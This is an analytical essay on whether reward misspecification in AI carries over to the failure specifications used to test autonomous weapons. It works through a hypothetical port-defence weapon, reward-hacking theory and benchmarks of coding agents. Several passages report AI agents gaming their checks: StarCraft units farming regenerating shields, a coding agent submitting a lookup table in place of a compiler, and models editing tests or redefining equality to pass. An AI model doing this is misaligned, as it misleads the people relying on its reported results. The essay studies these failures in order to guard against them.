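# Where the analogy between weapon failure specifications and misspecified AI rewards breaks down

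## The two kinds of formula and the argument that links them

An autonomous weapon picks targets and fires on them without a person approving each shot. Testers write formulas that define when such a weapon has failed. AI developers also write formulas, called reward functions, that score how well a learning system has done. They have long seen systems score well on the formula while defeating its purpose, and many people expect the same problem in weapons. Whether they are right depends on how people use each formula.

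The standard American definition of an autonomous weapon covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." It appears in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for engineers who test these systems. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can carry out the whole engagement alone while a person watches and can step in.

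Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the Israeli Harpy drone as an early example of an autonomous weapon. From the early 1990s, it could detect, attack and destroy enemy radars. A recent example is the V2U, a Russian drone that reportedly uses AI to find and strike targets with no operator involved. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on how a military chooses to use it. Anduril's Altius drones can fly an entire mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target.

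International forums use no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The American definition may also change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the underlying directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

None of the definitions of an autonomous weapon requires machine learning. In a fixed-logic weapon, the developers write the decision rules themselves, such as a rule that treats a radar contact as hostile if it has a certain speed and heading. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training. Weapons of either kind can count as autonomous, but the difference between them matters more to the analogy than their degree of autonomy.

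### Testing a weapon against a formula

Testers cannot wait for such a weapon to cause accidents among real ships, so they simulate many encounters. Each run produces a record of every vessel's position at every moment, what the sensors reported, when the weapon fired and where it aimed. A failure specification is a formula that determines from this record whether the weapon failed. Testers can write it in a temporal logic, a formal language that combines comparisons ("the distance is above 2 km") with terms about time, such as "always", "until" and "within three seconds". Writing the formula takes some effort, but a computer can then use it to check thousands of runs without anyone watching them.

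Software engineers use the term test oracle for whatever decides whether a test run passed or failed. A panel of officers who review the recordings would be a test oracle, and so is a failure specification when testers use it only to judge test runs.

Random runs are a slow way to find rare failures. Falsification is an automated search for conditions under which a system violates its specification. The search program picks the conditions of an encounter (how many boats, on what courses, in what weather, with how much sensor noise), and the simulator runs the encounter with the weapon's software making the decisions. The program then scores the record against the formula and uses the scores so far to pick new conditions that may produce a worse result. It stops when it finds a failure or runs out of time. This method doesn't require examining the inner workings of the weapon's software, which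 is often too complicated to prove things about directly.

The search needs more than a yes or no for each run, because if every passing run looks the same, the program can't tell which one came close to failing. The robustness score measures the margin by which a run satisfied or violated the formula, and is positive for a pass and negative for a failure. According to *Stochastic Local Search*, a paper on falsification methods, Fainekos and Pappas worked out such a score for one temporal logic, and Donzé and Maler for another. Slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America show two signals that satisfy the same formula, one with a score of 5 and the other with 0.5. A search program would concentrate on conditions like those that produced the 0.5.

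A search that finds no failure proves little, though. *Stochastic Local Search* points out that most of these techniques are often ineffective when the score changes abruptly or has many separate low points. There are more sophisticated variants, such as adaptive stress testing, in which a learning agent controls the disturbances and seeks the most likely path to failure, but all of these methods take the formula as given.

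### A weapon that guards a port

A hypothetical example illustrates the gap between formula and purpose. A fixed-logic weapon at the entrance of a busy port defends it against small, fast attack boats. Any sailor would understand the intent of the navy that owns it, which is that the weapon must never fire on or near people whom a reasonable commander would recognise as civilians.

No simulator can evaluate that sentence, so the testers use something they can measure, the identity signals that many ships broadcast from a radio device called a transponder. Their failure specification requires that whenever the weapon fires, the nearest vessel broadcasting an identity signal is more than 2 km from the aim point.

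The robustness score follows from the formula in two steps. A single shot's margin is its distance to the nearest broadcasting vessel minus 2 km. Because the rule has to hold for every shot, the score of the whole run is the smallest margin over all shots:

robustness = the minimum, over all shots *i*, of (*dᵢ* − 2 km)

Here *dᵢ* is the distance for shot *i*. Suppose the weapon fires three times in one run, at distances of 3.1, 2.4 and 5.0 km. The margins are 1.1, 0.4 and 3.0 km, so the run scores 0.4 km, the smallest of the three, and passes.

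If a fishing boat without a transponder is 0.3 km from one of the aim points, the score is still 0.4 km and the run still passes. The calculation does not include the distance to that boat, so testers cannot tell from the scores alone that the boat was there, however many runs they examine.

The formula also fails a run if the weapon shoots at an attack boat 1.9 km from a broadcasting cargo ship, although a commander might well have ordered that shot. A weapon that never fires cannot fail, because without shots there are no margins to measure. Testers would catch this problem with a separate requirement that the weapon stop attackers. The fishing boat problem is harder to catch because the simulator's ordinary output doesn't show it.

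An encounter like this one is an uncounted case: the weapon can act wrongly in it without the formula recording a failure. A little bookkeeping shows how much such cases matter. Let *s* be the share of all encounters that are uncounted cases. Let *r* be the rate at which the weapon goes for a wrong engagement in them, and let *c* be the share of those engagements that people stop in time. Then:

unrecorded wrong engagements per 1,000 encounters = 1,000 × *s* × *r* × (1 − *c*)

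If *s* = 0.01, *r* = 0.2 and *c* = 0, then 10 out of 1,000 encounters are uncounted cases. In 2 of those 10, the weapon fires where it should not and nobody stops it. The formula does not count either of them.

These numbers, like the port, are invented, so 2 per 1,000 is not an estimate for any real weapon. The equation is useful because anyone worried about a loophole has to specify which of the three factors the loophole changes, and by how much.

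The multiplication is exact as long as all three numbers describe the same weapon in the same waters, but changing one factor may change the others. If engineers improve the decision rules and *r* falls, the navy may respond by moving the weapon to a more crowded channel, which raises *s*. Operators who have not seen a mistake in months may stop looking for one, which lowers *c*. An *r* measured in clear daylight is also a poor estimate for a port where the unmarked boats mostly come out at night.

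### Rewards and what agents do with them

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system, called the agent, acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that receives a positive number for moving a mug towards the sink and a negative one for breaking it. Over a very large number of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions with high total reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that links what the agent observes to what it does.

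The reward function is the score that the system is trained to maximise. A designer may have a detailed idea of a tidy kitchen, but the training algorithm uses only the score. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward function and what the designer wants.

One case in the collection comes from a set of training battles that Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues built in the strategy game StarCraft II. Two armies fight, and a separate agent controls each unit on the learning side. The agents were meant to coordinate and defeat the enemy quickly. A reward for victory alone comes too late in a battle to teach much, so the designers also rewarded damage along the way, measured as the points that enemy units lost from their health or shields. But one of the game's races, the Protoss, has shields that grow back, so agents could earn more reward from a living unit each time its shields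 recovered. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to avoid killing these units when they could, let the shields regenerate, and then shoot them down again, repeatedly.

This is specification gaming, also called reward hacking: behaviour, found by optimisation, that scores well on the formula and defeats its purpose. The agents did not misunderstand anything. They had no access to the purpose, and the training had selected for exactly what the formula measured. (When the designers closed this loophole, the agents went on to break the game's simulator. Learning behaviour that works only because a simulator is wrong goes by the name of simulator exploitation.)

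Misspecification and gaming are different, but the analogy with weapons tends to treat them as one. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) separates them in a small experiment. A simulated cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of which contain dirt. It can carry the dirt to a bin or pull a rug over it. The reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty, so a cell where a rug hides the dirt counts as clean.

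Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran each on 20 layouts. The policy that hid the dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor, and the one that took the dirt to the bin averaged 23.9. The formula scored them almost equally, although the first disposed of no dirt and the second disposed of 3.6 pieces on average. So the reward was badly misspecified before any learning had taken place, but a robot running the second policy would still have cleaned the floor.

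Osei then trained an agent on the sensor's reward. The agent scored 23 without delivering a single piece of dirt, partly because hiding dirt takes one action, which an agent will find by chance, while disposal takes several actions in the right order. Osei built the loophole on purpose and used one fixed layout for training, so the experiment doesn't show how often gaming happens elsewhere. It does show how training can turn a flaw already in the reward formula into behaviour.

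Optimisation pressure is the degree to which a system's behaviour is selected for its score on a formula. Training put Osei's agent under a lot of it, while the hand-written honest policy was under none because its author did not use the sensor to decide what the policy should do.

### The argument from one to the other

With both formulas on the table, the case for treating them alike goes roughly as follows.

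1. A failure specification and a reward function each stand for a human judgement.
2. Each omits part of that judgement.
3. Something exploits the omission.
4. Therefore the dangers known from misspecified rewards arise with failure specifications too, and the same remedies apply.

The conclusion could affect how a navy spends its money. Osei's remedy was to penalise the agent for hiding dirt or leaving it undelivered, and to add demonstrations of honest cleaning to the training. The agent then stopped using the rug and delivered two of the four pieces. A navy that accepts the analogy might pay for an equivalent remedy for weapons, though it is unclear what that would be, instead of paying for surveys of the fishing fleet or more people at the consoles.

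The formulas clearly stand for judgements. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive behind the American definition, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has defined that phrase precisely, and in a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, American diplomats at the United Nations described it as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. The port's "reasonable commander" is the same kind of standard. People can apply it to a particular case far more easily than they can write it out beforehand.

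The best evidence for the omissions comes from the Pentagon's own testers. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, a set of requirements is in theory enough for an outside firm to build an acceptable system and for a test organisation to check it. Meeting this standard is manageable for hardware, power and communications, but often not for autonomous behaviour, for which the guidebook describes requirements that are too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable or poorly defined.

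Its worked example is a robot arm that must avoid objects while it picks up a tool. When a team of systems engineers with no background in autonomy tries to specify this, they tend to fail in one of two ways. Sometimes they write down everything, and produce requirements that conflict (the arm shall not contact objects, the arm shall grasp the tool) and requirements with loopholes. For example, an order not to touch "the objects listed in reference X" has a loophole because no list can include everything that might turn up in the workspace. At other times they remove whatever looks untestable, which leaves the designer with a high-level goal and no idea what the machine has to do.

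The port formula is a maritime version of reference X. It lists only vessels that broadcast an identity signal, so it omits the fishing boat, which doesn't broadcast one.

The testers could lengthen the list by adding every radar contact that moves like a fishing boat, or every craft under a certain speed, and they probably should. Each addition that works lowers *s*, but a longer list is unlikely to bring *s* to zero. As the Department of Defense guidebook explains, autonomous systems work in uncertain environments, and the people who write the requirements cannot know in detail what the system will meet. Traditional plans for using a weapon also leave many assumptions unstated, because human crews can be relied on to infer them. A crew does not need a written order to spare a boat with nets over the side, but a simulator's formula has to include that rule explicitly. Toyota's engineers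 met the same difficulty with cars, and wrote in their slides that "Never crash" is not a sufficient requirement because it lacks the "unless" that would state its exceptions.

Some of the official advice may even widen the gap. The Department of Defense recommends using measurable goals whenever possible, which is sound advice for anyone who has to run a test. But it also leads testers to replace "people whom a reasonable commander would recognise as civilians" with a distance to the nearest transponder. The guidebook acknowledges that some qualitative goals are difficult to quantify, and it asks engineers to document the constraints they have assumed. If the port's testers did so, their file would at least state that "all civilian vessels broadcast an identity signal", and someone who knows the harbour could object.

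So the first half of the argument is well supported. Rewards and failure specifications are both partial substitutes for a judgement, and a better drafting process reduces what they leave out but doesn't eliminate it.

The guidebook's account of requirements does not show that anything exploits the omission. It describes loopholes as a source of "risk and fragility" in a design, holes that a system may fall into. In StarCraft, the agents found the shield loophole during training, which rewarded them for using it until it became their normal way to fight. At the port, by contrast, a wrong engagement as described so far requires an unmarked boat to be in the wrong place and the weapon's rules to misjudge the scene, and the omission makes neither event more likely.

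Exploitation would mean that some process drives *s* or *r* above the level that chance and ordinary error would produce, and does so because of a gap in the formula. With *s* at 0.01 and *r* at 0.2, the weapon makes two wrong engagements per 1,000 encounters, a grave defect that careful people might find and reduce. That rate would rise if something steered encounters towards the unmarked boats or shaped the weapon to fire in cases the formula misses. The cause could be the weapon itself, the training that produced it, the search program that tests it, or the enemy who decides when to send the boats.

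## Judging a finished weapon and training an agent are different uses of a formula

The port's testers and the designers of the StarCraft agents both simulated encounters and scored them with a formula. The testers used their formula as a test oracle, which only judges a weapon that already exists. The designers' reward function selected the agents' behaviour during training, so a different formula would have produced different agents.

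A fixed-logic weapon has the same decision rules after a thousand test runs as it had at the start. If the testers changed the 2 km in their formula to 3 km, they might count more runs as failures, but the weapon would still fire at exactly the same boats.

### A single weapon leaves nothing to select

A formal definition makes the difference exact. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compared two ways of scoring the same set of policies: a true objective, and a proxy that stands in for it. They call the two hackable if the set contains a pair of policies that the proxy and the true objective rank in opposite order. Write P for a policy's average score on the proxy and T for its average score on the true objective. Then the set must contain policies π and π′ with

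P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′)

A process that moves from π to π′ improves the proxy score and makes the real result worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values the three rooms equally. Suppose the owner rewards only the attic. That reward is hackable because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the reward never reverses the owner's ranking of two cleaning plans, so it isn't hackable. An omission therefore doesn't by itself make a formula hackable.

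At the port, a policy is a complete set of decision rules for the weapon. The proxy is the number of failures that the formula counts (fewer is better), and the true objective is the navy's intent. The definition needs two policies, but a navy with one finished weapon has only one, so no reversal is possible, whatever the formula leaves out. Leaving out the fishing boats is then a measurement error. It gives the testers a false belief about the weapon but doesn't change the weapon, which still makes about 2 unrecorded wrong engagements per 1,000 encounters. However many tests the team runs, *r* stays at 0.2.

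A measurement error can still kill people, because the navy may field a weapon that it would otherwise have scrapped. But the error is easier to correct than a learned habit, since nothing has adapted to the old formula. Once the testers add the fishing boats, the new scores show a defect the weapon always had. In StarCraft, by contrast, the agents responded to a closed loophole by breaking the simulator.

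Whether a proxy is hackable depends on which policies are in the set. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set contains every possible policy, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does or ranks them all equal. For any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, at least one useful proxy differs from the true objective and is still unhackable, but there is no guarantee that the testers have found it.

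Suppose the port's developers have a second version of the weapon. Version A is the one with *r* = 0.2. Version B relies heavily on transponders. It holds fire near any vessel that broadcasts and treats a missing signal as strong evidence of an attack. For simplicity, assume that every recorded failure is real and that nobody intervenes.

| Per 1,000 encounters | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
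| Failures that the formula records | 4 | 3 |
| Uncounted cases | 10 | 10 |
| Rate of wrong engagements in them (*r*) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Wrong engagements that the formula misses | 2 | 5 |
| All wrong engagements | 6 | 8 |

Version B scores better but is the worse weapon, so the pair is hackable. A navy that chooses by score will buy B, and *r* at the port will be 0.5, even though no one trained anything. A fixed-logic weapon is safe from the formula's gaps only as long as nobody uses the scores to choose a weapon.

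Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, because some process still has to find the bad policy. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect rewards by hand in nine settings and saw hacking in five of them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what a navy would want to know. It counts a proxy as hackable if the policy with the best proxy score does worse on the true objective than a given base policy. With Version A as the base, the proxy is hackable if the best-scoring design would make more than 6 wrong engagements per 1,000.

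### How much choosing by score inflates the score

A simple model shows how the pressure grows with the number of designs. Each design's measured score is the sum of its true quality and an error. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error covers everything that separates the score from the purpose, including luck in the test encounters and omissions such as the fishing boats.

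The navy scores N designs and picks the highest. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of any score above the mean is quality and half is error. The scores have a standard deviation of √2. If κ stands for the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, the best score averages √2 × κ, and half of that is

overstatement = κ / √2

For N = 1, 10 and 100, κ is 0, about 1.54 and about 2.51.

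| Designs scored (N) | Average score of the best | Its average true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

With one design, the score is right on average. When the navy picks the highest-scoring of a hundred, it expects a weapon 3.55 standard deviations better than the typical design and gets one that is 1.77 better, which is still much better than a random pick. In this model, selection always helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) makes the same point about normal errors: true quality keeps rising with the measured score, only more slowly. An inflated score is therefore weaker evidence of anything like the StarCraft loophole than it seems.

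A pass mark has a similar effect even if each maker submits a single design. If the navy buys every design that scores above average, their scores exceed their true quality by about 0.56 on average, because designs with lucky errors are more likely to pass.

More testing fixes part of this problem. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the best-scoring rewrite whenever it beat the current version. With only 16 test questions, the final version's score exceeded its accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Luck averages out over a larger sample, so little of it remains when a team simulates thousands of encounters. More runs don't correct the omission, because the formula leaves the fishing boat out of every run.

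### Engineers who revise until the tests pass

Few weapons are tested once and left unchanged. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends iterative and continuous testing. A newer Pentagon instruction, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), calls for automated tests that give developers feedback with every code change. (Department of War is the current administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense.) Developers see a failure, change the rules and run the tests again until the failure is gone. Specifications for fixed-logic weapons therefore exert some pressure, because the scores affect which rules developers keep.

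The pressure is usually weak, though, because ten versions of one weapon share most of their code and therefore most of their errors. Selection therefore has less variation to act on than it would with ten independent designs, and less than the 1.09 in the table suggests.

Engineers also know what the weapon is for. Suppose a test run fails because the weapon fired 1.9 km from a cargo ship, and an engineer finds that the radar software had merged two vessels into one. A better tracker removes the failure and probably also helps the weapon tell fishing boats from attack boats, so *r* falls even though the formula doesn't measure it. A hurried colleague might instead add a rule that blocks any shot within 2 km of a transponder. The score improves just as much, but *r* doesn't change. Adding that rule and also loosening the criteria for firing at silent boats, to keep up the number of attackers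 stopped, produces Version B.

All three engineers would report the same passing tests. Testers would have to read each change to tell whether the engineer worked on the cause of the failure or on the verdict.

Hu and Tang's experiment gives some idea of revision by a process with much less understanding. In each round, a language model saw the current instruction, a task description and four failures, and wrote four new versions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39 per cent of the rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace, depending on the setting. Most of these models were small and engineers do better, but a tired team that adjusts thresholds a week before a deadline may be closer to this than it would like. If the team hands the thresholds to a program that tries 10,000 combinations overnight, the number of candidates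 is no longer small either. (Retraining a learned controller on the failures that testers find goes further still.)

### Makers who are paid to pass

A contract can add financial pressure. Suppose the navy pays only if the weapon records fewer than 2 failures in 1,000 simulated encounters. The maker knows the formula, and time spent on recognising fishing boats doesn't help the maker get paid.

The car industry provides a clear documented case of designing to a test. In 2012 IIHS, an American nonprofit that rates cars for safety, introduced a test in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. Carmakers changed their designs and ratings improved. In *Small overlap gap* (2016), IIHS reported running the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all with the top rating on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson protected the passenger equally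 well by the institute's standards, and the others' results ranged from poor to acceptable.

According to Just Auto, the crash pushed the structure of the Toyota RAV4 up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and the door opened. For the Nissan Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the impact tore off the pillar that holds the door hinges. Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* attributes the differences to some makers strengthening only the side that IIHS tested. That doesn't fully explain them, because two of the models looked symmetrical and still did substantially worse on the passenger's side.

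IIHS then made a good or acceptable passenger-side result a condition of its highest award, starting with the 2018 model year. *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (The Truth About Cars, 2017) reported that none of the midsize cars IIHS tested in 2017 had a poor or marginal structure on that side. These were different models from the SUVs, so the comparison is loose, but the result fits the idea that carmakers build what the test measures.

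They also made real safety improvements. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* found that a driver in a good-rated vehicle was 12 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in a poor-rated one. As in the arithmetic above, selection on an imperfect score improved actual quality while also inflating the impression of it.

Carmakers neglected the passenger's side, but nothing in these accounts suggests that they weakened it. Similar neglect at the port would leave *r* at 0.2. If the maker cut Version A's recorded failures from 4 to 1 per 1,000 and did nothing else, the navy would see an improvement of three quarters. Total wrong engagements would fall from 6 to 3, a real improvement of one half. The navy would have a better weapon, though it would be too confident in it.

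Cost-cutting is more dangerous than neglect. Suppose the maker removes an expensive camera that could show nets and crew, because a transponder receiver is enough to pass. If *r* rises to 0.5 as a result, the weapon makes 5 unrecorded wrong engagements per 1,000. Adding the 1 recorded failure brings the total back to 6, which cancels the apparent improvement. This is exploitation in the full sense, because *r* rose as a result of a gap in the formula, and a budget and a pass mark were enough to make the maker exploit it.

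A famous defence procurement case shows something different, though it looks similar. The KC-46 is a tanker aircraft that Boeing built for the US Air Force under a fixed-price contract. It refuels other aircraft in flight through a boom. According to the DoD Inspector General (2021), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the 38 tankers that Boeing had delivered could not refuel the A-10 attack aircraft, and the Air Force issued contract changes worth $100 million to redesign the boom. The Air Force paid because it had approved the boom's design in 2016, according to Defense News (2021).

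The watchdog blamed programme officials for managing the boom's development and testing ineffectively, and did not report that Boeing had shaped the boom to satisfy a test. The contract's standards also caught serious problems. *KC-46 Tanker Modernization* (2019), by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the Air Force accepted the first aircraft with critical defects that did not meet those standards, and withheld 20 per cent of the price until Boeing fixed them. The failure was mostly one of measuring too little and too late. The case is therefore poor evidence that weapon makers game their acceptance tests, though the example of the cars shows that manufacturers can act on that incentive.

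### Coding agents that write for the test suite

A fixed-logic weapon doesn't learn, but its code may now come from an AI coding agent that searches through many versions. These agents are programs built on language models that write software, run the tests, read the errors and try again with little human help. If such an agent writes the port weapon's rules, the result is still ordinary code with no trained parts, but the process that produced it looks much more like training than a team of engineers' work does.

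The Pentagon encourages AI-assisted software development. Harper reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026) that officials called AI assistance a "significant force multiplier". The Pentagon's instruction, which took effect on September 8, 2026, treats AI-generated code as unverified input. A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and the developers remain accountable for the result. AI-written tests go through the same kind of review as hand-written ones. The rules that determine when a weapon fires are clearly safety-critical, so someone should read Version B before it is deployed in a harbour.

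That safeguard is real but limited. The instruction doesn't cover research and prototype software until it moves into acquisition or operational use, by which time an agent may have made thousands of changes. It also directs evaluators to accept validated results from automated tests as evidence about operational performance, if the tests are realistic enough. Evaluators could then approve the agent's work partly on the basis of the results that guided it, and the table above predicts an inflated score in that situation. The instruction requires evaluators to assess the data separately for the two purposes, but reassessing the same data won't show what the formula left out.

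Fielding software quickly makes this harder. In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2026), who have both served as the Pentagon's director of operational testing, warn that it can field software faster than anyone can objectively assess it. They also describe early AI tools that generate test cases from written requirements. At the port, such a tool would start from the words "vessel broadcasting an identity signal" and produce a thousand tests that correctly check the wrong requirement. An article in War on the Rocks predicts that small unmanned platforms will gain most from AI-accelerated software because their assurance processes are less onerous. Many autonomous weapons are likely to be on such platforms.

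*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examines whether coding agents game tests. It gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. For each task, the agents received a full written specification and a visible set of tests, each of which checked one feature. The researchers withheld a second set that combined the same features, as a real user would. A genuine solution to the specification should pass both sets, so the gap between the two pass rates measures how far the visible score overstates the quality of the work.

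Agents reached nearly perfect scores on the visible tests almost everywhere, but did much worse on the hidden ones. In the most striking case, the agent was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a computer can run. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the correct outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted software that looked up the answers. This software passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the lookup table because it had the higher visible score, even though the genuine compiler did better on the hidden tests. The two programs are a hackable pair in the sense of Skalse and colleagues.

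Deliberate exploits like that were rare. More often, agents wrote separate pieces of code that each satisfied a test but didn't work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. This failure resembles the carmakers' neglect of the passenger's side more than cheating, and may be the more likely fault in a weapon.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested directly for cheating by altering tests to contradict the written specification, so that an agent could pass only by violating the specification. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one set of realistic software repairs, despite instructions to stop and report flawed tests. It passed 2.9 per cent of a set of simpler, single-file problems. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the answer needed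 to pass, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

Better-protected tests can resist cheating. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) audited 20 very long software tasks and found attempted exploits on 15 of them, but no exploit earned any reward. The attempts used between 5 and 45 per cent as much text as honest work on the same task, so the incentive to cheat will persist. Much depends on who controls the tests. *Truthgate* (2026) notes that common benchmarks run their tests on the files that the agent leaves behind, which a cheating agent can change. A navy should keep the port simulator and the failure specification where the coding agent can't edit them.

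Even then, the weapon's code could go wrong in two ways. The agent might write rules that fit the particular test encounters, for example because civilian ships in the simulator always start from the same five anchorages. Testers would find that problem by running fresh encounters, just as the hidden tests exposed the lookup table. Or the agent might write Version B, which fits the formula. Testers would miss that problem even with fresh encounters, because they would score them with the same formula. Zhao and colleagues could see their gap only because the hidden tests checked things that the visible ones didn't.

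Automatic checks for contradictions wouldn't catch the fishing boat problem either. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a system that translates a task and its tests into formal logic and tries to prove that no program could satisfy both. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it missed 8.1 per cent of conflicts, against 39.8 per cent for a language model that simply judged each case. But a weapon that spares everyone would satisfy both the port formula and the navy's intent, so the system couldn't prove a conflict between them, even though the formula has a loophole.

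### A dozen revisions and a million updates

If training only selected from a larger number of designs, it would differ modestly from human revision. In the normal model, picking the best of a million independent designs overstates quality by about 3.4, less than twice as much as picking the best of a hundred. Training differs more than that because each update starts from the result of the last one.

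Gao and colleagues measured this with language models. They used a large model's scores in place of human judgement, trained smaller models to imitate those scores, and then optimised a language model against the imitation. They did this either by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score, or by reinforcement learning. They measured how far behaviour moved from its starting point using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For the best of n answers it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 answers, 3.6 for 100 and only about 10 for 60,000. Under reinforcement learning it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Selecting among answers stays close to what the original model would have produced, while training can move a long way from it.

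Distance alone doesn't make training worse. Gao and colleagues found the two methods fairly similar at equal scores on the imitation, and reinforcement learning even reached a higher peak of true quality. But with enough optimisation the true score began to fall, which cannot happen if the errors behave like the independent normal errors in the table.

The formula and the purpose may well agree only over a familiar range of designs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the change can be hard to anticipate because it can be sharp. Among weapons that engineers would normally design, those that fire fewer shots near marked ships are probably also better at recognising unmarked boats, since both depend on good sensors and careful rules. A long search can go beyond those designs and may find a weapon that reads transponders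 perfectly but ignores everything else, so that a good score no longer indicates safety.

A dozen human revisions rarely get that far, partly because there are so few and partly because an engineer would immediately reject such a weapon. The process would resemble training if a program proposed the changes, the score alone decided which to keep, and each version kept became the starting point for the next round. Coding agents can do all of this. Zhao and colleagues found that longer searches did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test results, and that the worst cases often got worse.

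Writing more tests helps only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler it grew by 25. Zhong and colleagues had more success changing the agent's situation. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but somewhat reduced honest performance. On another set of contradictory tasks, letting the agent stop and call for a human reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54 to 9 per cent, but helped much less with another company's model.

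For the port, this suggests the navy should ask the maker how many versions it scored and what produced them, and should treat a score reached after thousands of automatic rounds as weaker evidence than the same score from a first attempt. It should also arrange a check that played no part in the selection. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh test questions removed the average bias from a reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The navy would need fresh encounters and a different judge, such as a panel of officers who watch recordings that include unmarked boats.

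## The test search can game the formula even when the weapon cannot

The program that searches for a weapon's failures may respond to the failure specification, even though a fixed-logic weapon doesn't. In adaptive stress testing, that program is a reinforcement learning agent, and the specification is part of its reward. The agent can therefore game the specification as it could any other reward function.

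### How adaptive stress testing works

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when their aircraft may be about to collide. Testers need a set E of states that count as failures, a probability for every disturbance, and a simulator that contains the system under test and its surroundings. A disturbance is anything random that affects the encounter, such as wind, sensor noise or another vehicle's movements.

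The agent chooses a disturbance, the simulator advances one step, and the system under test reacts. The simulator then returns the probability of that disturbance, whether the new state is in E, and a measure of how close the run has come to failure. This continues until the run fails or reaches its time limit. Over thousands of runs, the agent learns which disturbances earn high rewards.

Almost any system will fail if the disturbances are bizarre enough, so the agent looks for the most likely path to a failure. If *sₜ* is the state at step *t*, *xₜ* the disturbance chosen there and *n* the last step, the problem is to

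maximise *p*(*x₀* | *s₀*) × *p*(*x₁* | *s₁*) × … × *p*(*xₙ₋₁* | *sₙ₋₁*), subject to *sₙ* being in E

Reinforcement learning adds rewards rather than multiplying them. Lee and colleagues therefore use logarithms, because the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product.

| Situation | Reward to the agent |
|---|---|
| The run ends in a failure | a fixed bonus, *R* |
| The run ends without a failure | −*d*, where *d* is the distance by which it missed one |
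| Any earlier step | the logarithm of the disturbance's probability |

At the port, E would contain every run that breaks the 2 km rule, and the robustness score could serve as *d*. Suppose one run ends in a failure after disturbances with a combined probability of 0.01, and another has a combined probability of 0.5 and misses failure by 0.4 km. The logarithms of these probabilities are −4.6 and −0.7. If *R* is 0, the near miss scores −1.1 and the failure scores −4.6. If *R* is 100, the failure scores 95.4 and the near miss still scores −1.1. Setting *R* too low therefore produces an agent that prefers likely near misses to the failures it is supposed to find. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) avoids this with a large penalty for every run that ends without a failure.

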